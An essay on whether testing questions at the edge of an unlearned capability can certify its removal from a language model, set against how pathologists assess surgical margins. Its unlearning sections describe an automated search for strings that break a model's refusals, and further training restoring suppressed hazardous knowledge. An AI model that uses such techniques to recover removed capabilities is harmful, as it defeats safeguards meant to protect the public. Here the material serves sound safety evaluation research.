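# Can sampling the edges of an unlearned capability certify its removal? A comparison with surgical margin assessment

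## What is being compared, and what would a certificate have to show?

Surgeons treat many solid tumours by cutting them out with a rim of normal-looking tissue. A pathologist then examines parts of the removed piece's outer cut surface, called the margin, under a microscope. The margin is positive if the pathologist finds tumour on it, and clear if the sections examined show none. The cut surface lay against tissue that is still in the patient, so tumour cells on it suggest that the surgeon cut through the tumour and left part of it behind. The surgeon may then operate again. Doctors call any tumour left in the patient residual tumour, whether or not the margin was clear.

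Machine unlearning is a similar attempt to remove something from a trained AI model. Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of writing well. That writing usually includes material the developer does not want the model to know, such as private records, copyrighted novels or laboratory methods for making a virus more dangerous. Training a new model without the material is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods alter the existing model to remove the chosen knowledge and keep everything else.

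After a model has been altered to remove a capability, the usual way to check whether the removal worked is to ask the model test questions. A check based on surgical margin assessment would ask them at the edge, the zone where the intended forgetting should stop, and treat clean results there as evidence that nothing hazardous is left further in. No published work seems to make this comparison.

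### Forget sets and retain sets

A developer uses examples to tell an unlearning method what to remove. The forget set represents what should go, and the retain set represents what should stay. *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and regulation, gives the standard formal version. A training procedure *A* turns a dataset *D* into a model. The forget set is part of *D*, and the retain set is the rest. An unlearning procedure succeeds if the models it produces are statistically close to those *A* would have produced from the retain set alone. A model trained on the retain set alone is a reference model, which shows how a model behaves when the material to be removed is truly absent.

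This definition suits a request to delete one person's records, where everyone can agree which data points are at issue. A capability is harder to specify. Nobody has a list of every document that taught a model virology, so a forget set for biological weapons can only approximate its target, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. A model may also rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it was supposed to keep, which Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard as a fundamental difficulty. For this reason, they consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning and the control of capabilities much less certain.

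### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark and a method that much of the later work on hazardous knowledge builds on. The benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

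The questions are called a proxy because they test knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous material. A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. The biology questions include the history of bioweapons, methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences, and research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible. The writers withheld another 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. In a later check of the proxy, a model's accuracy on the withheld questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

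The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one fairly early layer, the seventh in the case of a small model called Zephyr-7B.
2. Draw a random direction **u** and hold it fixed.
3. Feed the model a piece of forget text, and measure how far its activations at the chosen layer lie from **u** multiplied by a constant *c*.
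4. Feed it a piece of retain text, and measure how far its activations lie from those of the frozen copy.
5. Add the two measurements, with a weight on the second, and adjust the model's weights to make the sum smaller, changing only the chosen layer and the two before it. Repeat from step 3 with fresh text for a few hundred updates.

With *h* for the activations at the chosen layer, the sum that RMU minimises is

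$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}_{t\ \text{in forget text}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2}_{t\ \text{in retain text}}$$

where α sets how heavily the second measurement counts. The direction itself turned out to be unimportant. What does the damage is the size of the activations, which grow so large on hazardous text that the later layers cannot make use of them.

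For biology, the forget text was the collection of research papers the question writers had worked from, and the retain text was Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but found that RMU performed better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. They applied RMU to three open models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after RMU, and blind guessing would score 25.

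| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The results in the first two columns made RMU the leading method, since the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B either left much of the hazardous knowledge in place or badly damaged the model. The last column shows RMU's side effect. Two of the models fell to chance on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material that nobody had meant to remove. With Wikipedia as the retain set, nothing in the training distinguished dangerous virology from textbook virology.

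Li and colleagues describe the drop on WMDP as nearly to random, which is fair, but all three models scored above the range expected from guessing. On 1,273 questions, a pure guesser would score between about 22.6 and 27.4 percent 95 times in 100. Some hazardous knowledge may have survived, or a test-taker with none may still be able to rule out some of the wrong options. A reference model's score would help distinguish these explanations, but there was none for WMDP.

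Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the altered models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated search for strings of characters that break a model's refusals. The search extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and had failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version, but they tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They cautioned that RMU, because it changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and in their own experiment further training brought back lost cybersecurity knowledge. Researchers usually call it suppression when the weights still hold knowledge that the model no longer shows, and removal when the weights no longer hold it.

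How much RMU removes also depends on the forget set. Zhu and colleagues ran it on Llama3-8B with three forget sets meant to represent the same subject. The model scored 71 percent on the biology questions before unlearning. Accuracy fell to about 28 percent with the experts' research papers as the forget set, but only to 49 percent with textbook chapters written by another AI model. It did not fall at all with a simple list of AI-written key facts about biosecurity.

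### Why a developer would want a certificate

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can tolerate some doubt about unlearning, because if a user gets hazardous answers, it can block the user, repair the model or withdraw it. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this setting, in which the provider can apply unlearning just before deploying the model.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone may download and run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can then no longer monitor or limit the use of a downloaded copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or discontinue it. Other people can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms or connect it to tools, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Release is irreversible in this sense, which makes every step before it more important,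 as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that much of the risk reduction has to move back to training. Unlearning is one of the few measures that are distributed with the weights, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, includes it among the possible safeguards for such models.

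Developers already need some argument for release. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how bad the worst case would be. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the resulting models still fell short of o3, a closed model that the company already offered. OpenAI was comparing the models with what was already available, not claiming that they lacked the hazardous capability. Other developers have come closer to claiming that. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), that some have justified publishing weights by pointing out that they filtered hazardous text before training. A certificate of unlearning would presumably help justify publication when a model had already been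 trained on that kind of text.

### Screen and certificate

A screen is a test that can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none. WMDP works well as a screen. If a supposedly unlearned model still answers 60 percent of the biology questions correctly, the unlearning has failed and no further testing is needed. A score of 31 percent rules out that kind of failure, but not others.

A certificate is stronger. It is a statement, with a stated probability of error, that a capability is absent over a stated range of inputs and uses. For example, it might state that, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, no English prompt of under a thousand words will get this model to give correct instructions for a named list of laboratory procedures. The language matters because *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that forgetting in one language generally does not carry over to others,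 while most studies test only English. The range of uses matters even more for open-weight models. Anyone can retrain them, so a certificate fit for release would have to cover retraining as well as prompts.

Nobody can currently issue such a statement for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck conclude in their survey that current tests cannot ensure that forgotten data is unrecoverable, and that no method with a formal guarantee is yet practical at this scale. People who build and test unlearning methods have similar doubts about their own measurements. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), which introduced a rival to RMU, warns of a "false sense of security" if a model keeps harmful knowledge that the metrics miss. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set, and found that unlearned models whose answers suggested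 success often still differed internally from the retrained ones. It asks what kind of forgetting the usual evaluations are "actually certifying".

### The argument from margins, in five assumptions

Margin assessment is attractive because it draws a conclusion about a large unseen region from a small examined one, and surgeons act on that conclusion every day. But inferring from a clear margin that a patient has no residual tumour requires several assumptions, and edge testing of a model would need a counterpart to each. All of them are affected by the fact that a pathologist examines the tissue that was removed, whereas unlearning produces no specimen, so the tester has to test the model that remains.

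1. Residue is joined to what the surgeon removed. If the tumour left in the patient is continuous with the tumour in the specimen, it has to cross the cut surface, and it will show there. The counterpart is that any hazardous knowledge which survives unlearning connects to the forgotten material in such a way that it shows in questions at the edge.

2. The examiner can find the edge. A specimen has a surface that the pathologist can see and handle. For a model, someone has to say which questions lie just outside the target, or only just inside it, and the model has to treat them as close to the target too.

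3. The places examined speak for the places not examined. Pathologists usually look at thin sections and not at the whole surface, and a tester can put only a finite number of questions out of an endless supply. Both take it that what they did not look at resembles what they did.

4. The test detects residue where residue is present. The probability that it does so is the test's sensitivity. A pathologist looking at the right spot has to recognise the tumour cells in it, and a test question on the right topic has to draw out the knowledge if the weights still hold it.

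5. Doctors have followed up earlier patients with the same result. They know roughly how often cancer returns after a clear margin in a given operation, and this record is what gives the words "clear margin" a known meaning. The counterpart would be a record of earlier unlearned models that passed the same test questions, together with what determined people later managed to get out of them.

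## How does a pathologist decide that a margin is clear, and how much of it is examined?

A pathologist who reports a clear margin has usually seen about 1 percent of it or less. How well that part represents the rest depends mainly on how the laboratory cuts the specimen and how the tumour grows.

### From the operating theatre to the microscope

Pathologists follow similar steps for most organs. *Axial slicing versus bivalving in the pathological examination of pancreatoduodenectomy specimens (APOLLO)* (Van Roessel, Soer and colleagues, 2021) describes them for an operation that removes the head of the pancreas and the neighbouring part of the gut.

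1. The pathologist works out which way round the specimen lay in the body, using its anatomy and marks left by the surgeon.
2. The pathologist paints each surface with ink of a different colour. Under the microscope, the ink later shows where the cut surface was and which side of the body it faced.
3. The specimen lies in formalin, a preservative that hardens it, for at least 24 hours.
4. The pathologist cuts it into slices 3 to 5 mm thick and picks out pieces to examine.
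5. A technician sets each piece in a block of wax, shaves off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and stains them so that the cells stand out. Cancer specimens in this trial typically yielded 16 blocks.
6. The pathologist looks for tumour cells and measures how close they come to the ink.

The distance required between the tumour and the cut edge for a margin to count as clear is a convention, and it varies. According to Schlitter and Esposito (2010), in *Definition of Microscopic Tumor Clearance (R0) in Pancreatic Cancer Resections*, North American guidelines for pancreatic cancer count a margin as positive only if tumour cells lie at the inked surface, while Britain's Royal College of Pathologists counts any tumour within 1 mm of it. For an early breast cancer called ductal carcinoma in situ, a joint guideline from the Society of Surgical Oncology, American Society for Radiation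 Oncology and American Society of Clinical Oncology favours a margin of at least 2 mm in patients who also have radiotherapy.

The measurement is also subject to error. The breast guideline warns that a specimen flattens after removal, which makes its margins look narrower than they were, and that ink can seep inwards and blur the position of the surface. A margin that looks wide enough on one section may also be positive on a deeper one.

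### Cutting across the margin or along it

In bread-loaf sectioning, the pathologist slices the specimen crosswise, usually every 2 to 4 mm for skin, and examines a thin section from each slice. The margin appears as a line along the edge of each section, so the pathologist can measure its distance from the tumour, but does not see the margin between sections.

En face sections run parallel to the margin and show a broad area of it at once. Horwich, MacKay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Specimen oriented intraoperative margin assessment* that these sections do not show how far away the tumour is when the surface is clean. Laboratories often combine the two methods. In van Roessel and colleagues' trial, pathologists took en face sections where the surgeon had cut through the pancreas and the bile duct, and sliced the rest crosswise.

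Mohs surgery, which the American surgeon Frederic Mohs began to develop in the 1930s, uses en face sections to examine nearly the whole margin of a skin cancer while the patient waits. Bittner, Cerci and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Mohs micrographic surgery*. The surgeon removes the visible tumour, then cuts a thin saucer of tissue from around and beneath the hole, with the blade at 45 degrees. Because the saucer's sides slope, a technician can press it flat until the sides and underside lie in one plane. The surgeon inks reference marks on the tissue and draws a matching map of the wound. The technician then freezes the tissue and cuts sections parallel to the flattened surface. If the surgeon sees tumour in a section, they use the map to locate it in the wound, remove another 1 to 2 mm there and repeat the process. Each round of laboratory work takes 20 minutes to an hour.

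Mohs surgeons usually describe this as examining 100 percent of the margin, which is a slight overstatement. A technician has to trim the frozen block before the first usable section comes off, and *Minimum Margins After Positive Mohs Surgery Stages Correlate With Histologic Facing Loss* explains that the trimmings include some of the true margin. Bittner and colleagues list other sources of error. Tissue can drop out of a section, loose bits of tumour can drift onto clean tissue, and the surgeon can misread the map. Tumour growing in separate patches can also be missed.

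Freezing the tissue does not by itself increase the share of the margin that is examined. In an ordinary tumour removal, the surgeon may ask for frozen sections to get a quick answer, but the laboratory still bread-loafs the specimen.

Doctors do not examine every margin en face, partly because of cost. Paradisi, Brunetti and colleagues (2026), in *Current and Future Perspectives in Mohs Micrographic Surgery for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancers*, note that Mohs surgery needs its own laboratory and specially trained staff, and that ordinary excision does about as well for low-risk tumours in less delicate places. Nguyen, Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on the use of fluorescence molecular imaging*, consider whole-margin examination impractical for large internal tumours, because the patient would have to stay under general anaesthesia while the laboratory processed the tissue. Zila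 and Tschandl (2022), in *Combining three‐dimensional histopathology with bread loafing and orientation without artificial coloring*, observe that examining the full margin of a very small specimen can use up the centre, which the pathologist needs to identify the type of tumour.

### Samples from the specimen and samples from the wound

Surgeons who want to know whether a margin is clear before they close the wound can take frozen sections from the specimen or from the wound. In a 2005 survey of American head and neck surgeons, 76 percent took them only from the wound.

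Horwich and colleagues compared results before and after a hospital in Nova Scotia changed how it checked margins in surgery for mouth and throat cancers. Under the old protocol, surgeons took samples from the wound. In 15 of 116 patients (12.9 percent), full examination of the specimen later found a positive margin. The wound samples had been clear in 12 of these patients, and the surgeon had taken none in the other three. All 15 margins were positive at the deep surface, which is hard to sample representatively. Under the new protocol, the surgeon took the specimen to the laboratory and inked it with the pathologist, and the frozen sections were taken from the specimen instead of the wound. Full examination later found a positive margin in 1 of 111 patients (0.9 percent).

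This was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the two periods were not identical. The new protocol also required surgeons to cut out more tissue immediately if they could see tumour within 5 mm of the deep margin, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the sliced specimen rather than from the frozen sections. The specimen shows where the tumour came closest to the cut, which surgeons can't see from the wound alone. Someone testing an unlearned model has no removed specimen to examine and can sample only what remains.

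### The share of the margin that anyone sees

Textbooks long put the share of the margin examined by bread-loafing at 1 to 2 percent, but nobody seems to have measured it before van Delft, Nelemans and colleagues did in *The illusion of conventional histological resection margin control* (2019). They took 20 specimens of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, from a hospital in Maastricht. A laboratory analyst cut each specimen every 2 to 3 mm and put two or three sections, each 0.003 mm thick, from each slice under the microscope. On average, the slides contained 0.19 percent of the margin's total area, with individual specimens ranging from 0.09 to 0.42 percent.

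Arithmetic gives a similar figure, since two such sections every 3 mm cover 0.2 percent of a specimen's length. The laboratory would have to cut and read 10,000 sections to see all of a specimen 3 cm long.

Van Delft and colleagues thought that 0.19 percent might be enough in most cases if the slices were spread over the whole specimen, but considered it unacceptable for high-risk tumours. Warne, Klawonn and Brodell (2022), in *The Math of Margins*, go further and argue that the percentage is misleading, because a slice also gives information about unexamined tissue. The cells of many skin cancers stick together and grow as one connected mass. Such a tumour cannot reach the tip of the specimen without passing through every slice before it, so if a slice contains no tumour, there should be none between that slice and the tip. Warne and colleagues describe the margin beyond a tumour-free slice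 as sampled by proxy.

They calculated its share for a specimen shaped like an elliptical cylinder. If *a* and *b* are half its length and half its width, *h* is its depth, *c* is its circumference, and the first tumour-free slice on each side lies a distance *x* from the centre, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{2h\int_{-\theta}^{\theta}\sqrt{a^2\sin^2 t+b^2\cos^2 t}\;dt \;+\; 2ab(\theta-\sin\theta\cos\theta)}{ch+\pi ab}, \qquad \theta=\arccos\frac{x}{a}$$

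The first term in the numerator is the side wall beyond the two slices, and the second is the base. For a specimen 3 cm long, 1 cm wide and 1 cm deep, with a speck of tumour in the middle and tumour-free slices right beside it, the share is 99.94 percent. Warne and colleagues put the share at 8.88 percent when the first tumour-free slices are 2 mm from the tips. They seem to have counted the side wall at only one tip, and the formula gives about 16 percent when both tips are included.

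The argument is sound for a compact tumour, but it does not cover the middle of the specimen, where the slices contain tumour and the tumour is usually nearest to the sides. A thin extension there can reach the margin between two slices that both look clear at the edge. Warne and colleagues also accept that their model is less accurate for infiltrative cancers, which send out finger-like extensions, and they leave aside recurrent tumours that grow in several places at once.

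### How often slices miss tumour on the margin

To measure how often bread-loafing misses a positive margin, researchers need specimens whose whole margin they have already seen by another method, such as those from Mohs surgery. *Accuracy of serial transverse cross-sections in detecting residual basal cell carcinoma* (Kimyai-Asadi and colleagues, 2005) used Mohs specimens from 42 small, well-defined facial carcinomas, removed with 2 mm of normal-looking skin. En face sections had shown tumour on the margin of every specimen, in 50 places altogether. The researchers laid transparent sheets over the slides, with parallel lines 4 mm apart to represent bread-loaf cuts, and noted where the lines crossed tumour on the margin.

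The lines crossed tumour 44 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 51 percent. This interval is narrower than the roughly 30 to 58 percent expected from 50 independent patches of tumour, so the count presumably includes several lines for the same patch. Only five of the patches were longer than 4 mm.

The geometry behind such results is simple. Suppose a patch of tumour on the margin has width *w*, measured along the length of the specimen, and the slices are a distance *d* apart. The position of the patch has nothing to do with where the knife happens to fall, so the distance from the start of the patch to the next slice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *d*. The slice hits the patch if that distance is no more than *w*. The probability of a hit is therefore

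$$P(\text{hit}) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{w}{d}\right)$$

With slices 4 mm apart, the laboratory finds a patch 1 mm wide a quarter of the time and always finds one 4 mm wide. Halving the spacing doubles the chance of finding a narrow patch but also doubles the work.

The 2005 result fits this formula. A tenth of the patches were wider than the spacing, so the lines were certain to hit them. For an overall rate of 44 percent, the lines had to hit about 38 percent of the rest, which would happen if those patches averaged 1.5 mm wide. That average is plausible for tumours less than 1 cm across, though a proper test would need the measured widths.

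In *Margin involvement after the excision of melanoma in situ*, Kimyai-Asadi, Katz and colleagues (2007) studied 36 cases of melanoma in situ, an early melanoma still confined to the top layer of the skin. In each case the first excision had left a positive margin, and tumour covered 1.4 mm of the margin on average. The table compares the detection rates they reported with those the formula gives for a patch 1.4 mm wide.

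| Distance between slices | Reported detection rate | Formula with *w* = 1.4 mm | Width that would give the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 58% | 100% | 0.58 mm |
| 2 mm | 37% | 70% | 0.74 mm |
| 4 mm | 19% | 35% | 0.76 mm |
| 10 mm | 7% | 14% | 0.70 mm |

The formula should overestimate detection at the closest spacings, because real patches vary in width. Once a patch is as wide as the spacing, extra width makes it no easier to find, so the wide patches don't offset the narrow ones that are missed. At a spacing of 10 mm this effect should nearly vanish, since few patches would be that wide, but the reported rate is still half what the formula gives. The reported rates would fit an average width of about 0.7 mm. Kimyai-Asadi and colleagues presumably calculated the rates another way, and the reason for the gap is unclear. They also concluded that slices would have to be 0.1 mm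 apart to catch every positive margin.

A working pathologist probably does somewhat better than these figures. The 2005 study counted a hit only when a line crossed tumour on the margin itself, but a pathologist who sees tumour close to the ink can order more sections from that area. Warne and colleagues say that conscientious pathologists habitually do this, but note that there is no uniform standard for how closely spaced a laboratory's slices must be.

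### What a clear result is worth

Even a test that misses more than half of positive margins can be useful, depending on how common positive margins are. Suppose that 20 percent of specimens have tumour somewhere on the margin and that slicing detects it in 44 percent of those. Of 1,000 specimens, 200 have tumour on the margin, and the pathologist finds it in 88 and misses it in 112. If the pathologist never mistakes normal tissue for tumour, the other 800 are all reported clear, which makes 912 clear results. Of these, 112 are false, so a clear result lowers the chance of tumour on the margin from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

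In general, if *p* is the share of specimens with tumour on the margin and *s* is the sensitivity of the test, then

$$\text{share of clear results that are false} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

A clear result in this example lowers the chance of tumour on the margin from 20 percent to 12 percent. With the sensitivity of 19 percent reported for melanoma in situ at the same spacing, it would lower the chance only to 17 percent. If surgeons left tumour on just 5 percent of margins, only 3 percent of clear results would be false, even at a sensitivity of 44 percent. When few clear results turn out to be false, the reason may therefore be that surgeons rarely leave tumour behind, more than that the test is good at detecting it.

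An unlearning test would need the same two numbers. Sensitivity is the harder one to measure. A Mohs surgeon can examine nearly all of a margin, but nobody can ask a language model every possible question to find out what a smaller set missed.

### How a stricter protocol changes the result

In pancreatic cancer, the share of margins that pathologists call clear has depended heavily on how they examine them. Schlitter and Esposito compiled 12 studies in which the share of positive margins ranged from 17 to 85 percent. Verbeke, Leitch and colleagues (2006) reported the highest figure, 22 of 26 cancers, in *Redefining the R1 resection in pancreatic cancer*, using a stricter protocol they had introduced. The protocol used several colours of ink, slices at right angles to the long axis of the gut, and many more samples, and it counted tumour within 1 mm of the margin as positive.

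Other hospitals saw similar jumps. *Most pancreatic cancer resections are R1 resections* (Esposito, Kleeff and colleagues, 2008) compared 111 operations examined under a standardised protocol with 188 earlier ones by the same surgical team at the same hospital. (R1 means the margin is positive under the microscope.) *Comparison of pathology sampling protocols for pancreatoduodenectomy specimens* (Vanoli and Grami, 2020) compared non-standardised sampling with two standardised protocols.

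Comparisons of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of more thorough sampling from the effect of a stricter definition. Nappo, Borzomati and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pathological Method and Clearance Definition*, separated the two by randomly assigning 168 specimens to Verbeke and colleagues' protocol or to each hospital's usual one, and then applying both definitions to every specimen. Van Roessel and colleagues' trial compared two ways of slicing and used the 1 mm definition throughout.

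| Study | Comparison | Positive margins |
|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues | before and after a standardised protocol | 14% and 76% |
| Vanoli and Grami | non-standardised sampling and two standardised protocols | 15%, and 70% and 74% |
| Nappo and colleagues, tumour at the ink | usual and strict protocol | 20% and 26% |
| Nappo and colleagues, tumour within 1 mm | usual and strict protocol | 57% and 61% |
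| van Roessel and colleagues, tumour within 1 mm | two ways of slicing | 55% and 60% |

In both trials the protocols gave similar results, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Changing the definition had a much larger effect, more than doubling the share of positive margins in the same specimens in both of Nappo and colleagues' groups. *Meta-analysis of radical resection rates and margin assessment in pancreatic cancer* (2015) also reports a large difference, with 70 to 80 percent of margins clear under the looser definition and 15 to 24 percent under the 1 mm rule.

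Sampling probably still matters. The usual protocols in Nappo and colleagues' trial were fairly thorough, with 36 blocks per specimen compared with 50 under the strict protocol, so the trial could not show what happens when a laboratory takes very few. Changing the definition multiplied the share of positive margins by at most 2.8 in that trial, while the share in Esposito and colleagues' hospital rose more than fivefold.

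The result of an unlearning test would depend on its pass mark in the same way. If models had to score no higher than 32 percent on the WMDP biology questions, two of the three that Li and colleagues altered with RMU would pass. If the limit were 35 percent, all three would pass.

Nappo and colleagues also compared each protocol's results with patient survival. Under the strict protocol, median survival was 20 months for patients with tumour at the ink and 36 months for those without. Under the usual protocols the medians were 28 and 37 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 84 patients, so this is modest evidence that thorough sampling makes the label more informative about survival, even when it hardly changes how many patients receive it.

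## What does a clear margin say about tumour left in the patient?

Tumour can remain in a patient despite a clear margin for two reasons. The pathologist may have missed tumour on the cut surface, as often happens when a laboratory examines only thin slices. Or the cut surface may be free of tumour while tumour remains elsewhere in the body. Examining the whole margin would solve only the first problem.

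Medical terminology tends to merge the claim that the margins are clear with the claim that no tumour is left in the patient. In 1987 the Union for International Cancer Control adopted a classification of residual tumour in which R0 means no tumour is left, R1 means the remaining tumour can be seen only under a microscope, and R2 means it is visible without one. Devaraja, Thakar and Paleri (2025), in *Assessment and interpretation of the status of surgical margins following resective surgery*, explain that an operation counts as R0 when every margin is clear, so evidence from the specimen determines a label that describes the patient.

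### How tumour can remain behind a clear margin

A clear margin does not rule out residual tumour, because tumour left in the patient is often separate from the part the surgeon removed.

Some cancers grow in several separate places. Pathologists have studied this in breasts removed whole, where they can search the tissue that a smaller operation would have left in the patient. *Society of Surgical Oncology–American Society for Radiation Oncology Consensus Guideline on Margins* (Moran, Schnitt and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Holland and colleagues of breasts that had seemed to contain a single tumour. Even when that tumour was no more than 2 cm across, 42 percent of patients had further cancer more than 2 cm away, and 10 percent had some more than 4 cm away. The specimens predate the era of mammography, which might now reveal some of these growths before surgery.

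Vaidya, Vyas and colleagues (1996), in *Multicentricity of breast cancer*, cut 30 whole breasts into slices 5 mm thick and found separate growths in 19. In 15 of those, some growths lay outside the quarter of the breast that held the main tumour. Morrow and Van Zee (2016), in *Margins in DCIS*, report that other researchers had performed mock lumpectomies on removed breasts, cutting out the tumour with a rim of tissue, and found carcinoma in the rest of the breast in 26 to 38 percent of patients. They write that this led many surgeons to conclude that only removing the whole breast would be enough.

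Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the early breast cancer for which guidelines favour a 2 mm margin, can grow along the ducts with gaps of healthy tissue in between. *Margins in Breast Cancer* (Pilewskie and Morrow, 2018) cites a study by Faverly and colleagues in which 90 percent of the most abnormal-looking cases grew continuously, but 70 percent of the least abnormal-looking ones had gaps. Most of the gaps were no wider than 5 mm. If the surgeon cuts through a gap, the margin can be clear even though a good deal of tumour remains in the patient.

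Requiring a wider margin helps with this, but only up to a point. Suppose the gap has width *g*, the surgeon is equally likely to cut it at any point, and the margin counts as clear if the cut is at least a distance *m* from the tumour in the specimen. Then

$$P(\text{clear margin, tumour beyond it}) = 1-\frac{m}{g} \qquad (g>m)$$

Under a 2 mm rule, no cut through a gap in the tumour narrower than 2 mm would produce a clear margin, but 60 percent of cuts through a 5 mm gap would. If the rule requires only that no tumour touch the ink, every cut through the 5 mm gap would produce a clear margin.

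Normal-looking tissue in the mouth may already be on the way to becoming cancer. Years of exposure to tobacco and alcohol can cause genetic changes that, according to Devaraja and colleagues, may extend several centimetres from the tumour. Doctors call this field cancerisation. A new cancer that later arises in this tissue will look like a recurrence, even if the surgeon removed every cell of the original tumour.

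Finally, cancer cells may have reached other organs before the operation. Michael, Broggio and colleagues (2026), in *Distant recurrence and margin involvement in invasive breast cancer*, followed 3,270 patients in Greater Manchester. Among those whose margins were clear by more than 2 mm, the probability of cancer returning within five years was 3.1 percent in or near the breast and 4.8 percent elsewhere in the body. In these patients, cancer was therefore more likely to return in parts of the body that a breast specimen cannot show.

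A language model could likewise lose everything near the forget set but keep a hazardous procedure it learned from unrelated text. Testing only the edges of the unlearned capability would not reveal that procedure.

### How often cancer returns after a clear margin

The best long-term evidence comes from B-06, a randomised trial that the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project began in 1976. The researchers assigned women with breast cancer to removal of the whole breast, lumpectomy alone, or lumpectomy followed by radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) reports on 1,851 of them. Within 20 years, cancer had returned in the same breast in 39.2 percent of the women who had lumpectomy alone and 14.3 percent of those who also had radiotherapy.

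Moran and colleagues note that B-06 was the only major trial of breast-conserving treatment to require a microscopically clear margin, so few, if any, of these recurrences can be due to positive margins. The recurrence rates of the two groups differ by about 25 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of the women treated by lumpectomy alone probably had something left in the breast that radiation would have destroyed. Radiation may also have prevented some new cancers, which would account for part of the difference.

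Survival did not differ significantly between the three groups. The death rate after lumpectomy alone was 1.05 times the rate after removal of the whole breast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.23. Lumpectomy does often leave tumour behind, as surgeons had thought, but they were wrong to infer from this that every patient needed the larger operation.

The joint guideline on ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) gives results from a pooled analysis of randomised trials of radiotherapy, separately for clear and positive margins. The table shows how many women had a recurrence in the same breast within ten years.

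| Margin | Surgery alone | Surgery and radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Positive | 48.3% | 24.2% |

A clear margin and radiotherapy each roughly halved the risk. Women with clear margins who had no radiotherapy fared about as well as women with positive margins who had it. The researchers assigned radiotherapy at random but could not assign margins, so the evidence for the effect of radiotherapy is stronger.

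Wider margins did not remove the risk either. In a separate group of 1,266 women who had surgery alone for DCIS, cancer returned within ten years in 41 percent of those with positive margins and 16 percent of those with margins clear by more than 10 mm.

Recurrence is a slow and indirect measure of residual tumour, because the tumour has to grow before anyone notices it. In the INSITE trial, at 14 American hospitals and clinics, surgeons looked for residual tumour during the operation. Patients received pegulicianine, a fluorescent imaging agent. After a standard lumpectomy, the surgeon scanned the cavity walls and removed more tissue wherever the signal suggested tumour. This is closer to testing an unlearned model than ordinary margin assessment is, because the surgeon examined what remained in the patient.

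Mass General's *Novel Intraoperative Fluorescence Guidance Identifies Residual Tumor During Lumpectomy* reports that fluorescence-guided surgery removed tumour left by the standard operation in 27 of 357 patients, or 7.6 percent. Standard assessment had found clear margins in 22 of the 27. CancerNetwork's *Fluorescence Guidance Meets Specificity Threshold in Breast Cancer* makes a weaker claim about these 22 cases, that the tumour came from sides of the cavity where the margin was clear. A patient can have a clear margin on one side and a positive one on another. Of the 22 deposits, 15 were more than 1 mm across.

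Lumicell, which makes the device, sponsored the trial with the US National Institutes of Health. The trial had no comparison group for recurrence. Its small control group existed only to discourage surgeons from cutting out less than usual because they expected the device to find the rest. INSITE is therefore good evidence that tumour remains behind some clear margins, but we can't tell from it how many of those 27 women would have had a recurrence after radiotherapy.

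The 27 are probably an undercount, because the device detected tumour in only 49.3 percent of the margins that contained it. The trial missed its target for sensitivity. When the device indicated no tumour, it was right 98 percent of the time, a figure the investigators emphasised. However, the reported accuracy figures are consistent with about 3 percent of margins containing tumour, so declaring every margin clear without looking would have been right about 97 percent of the time.

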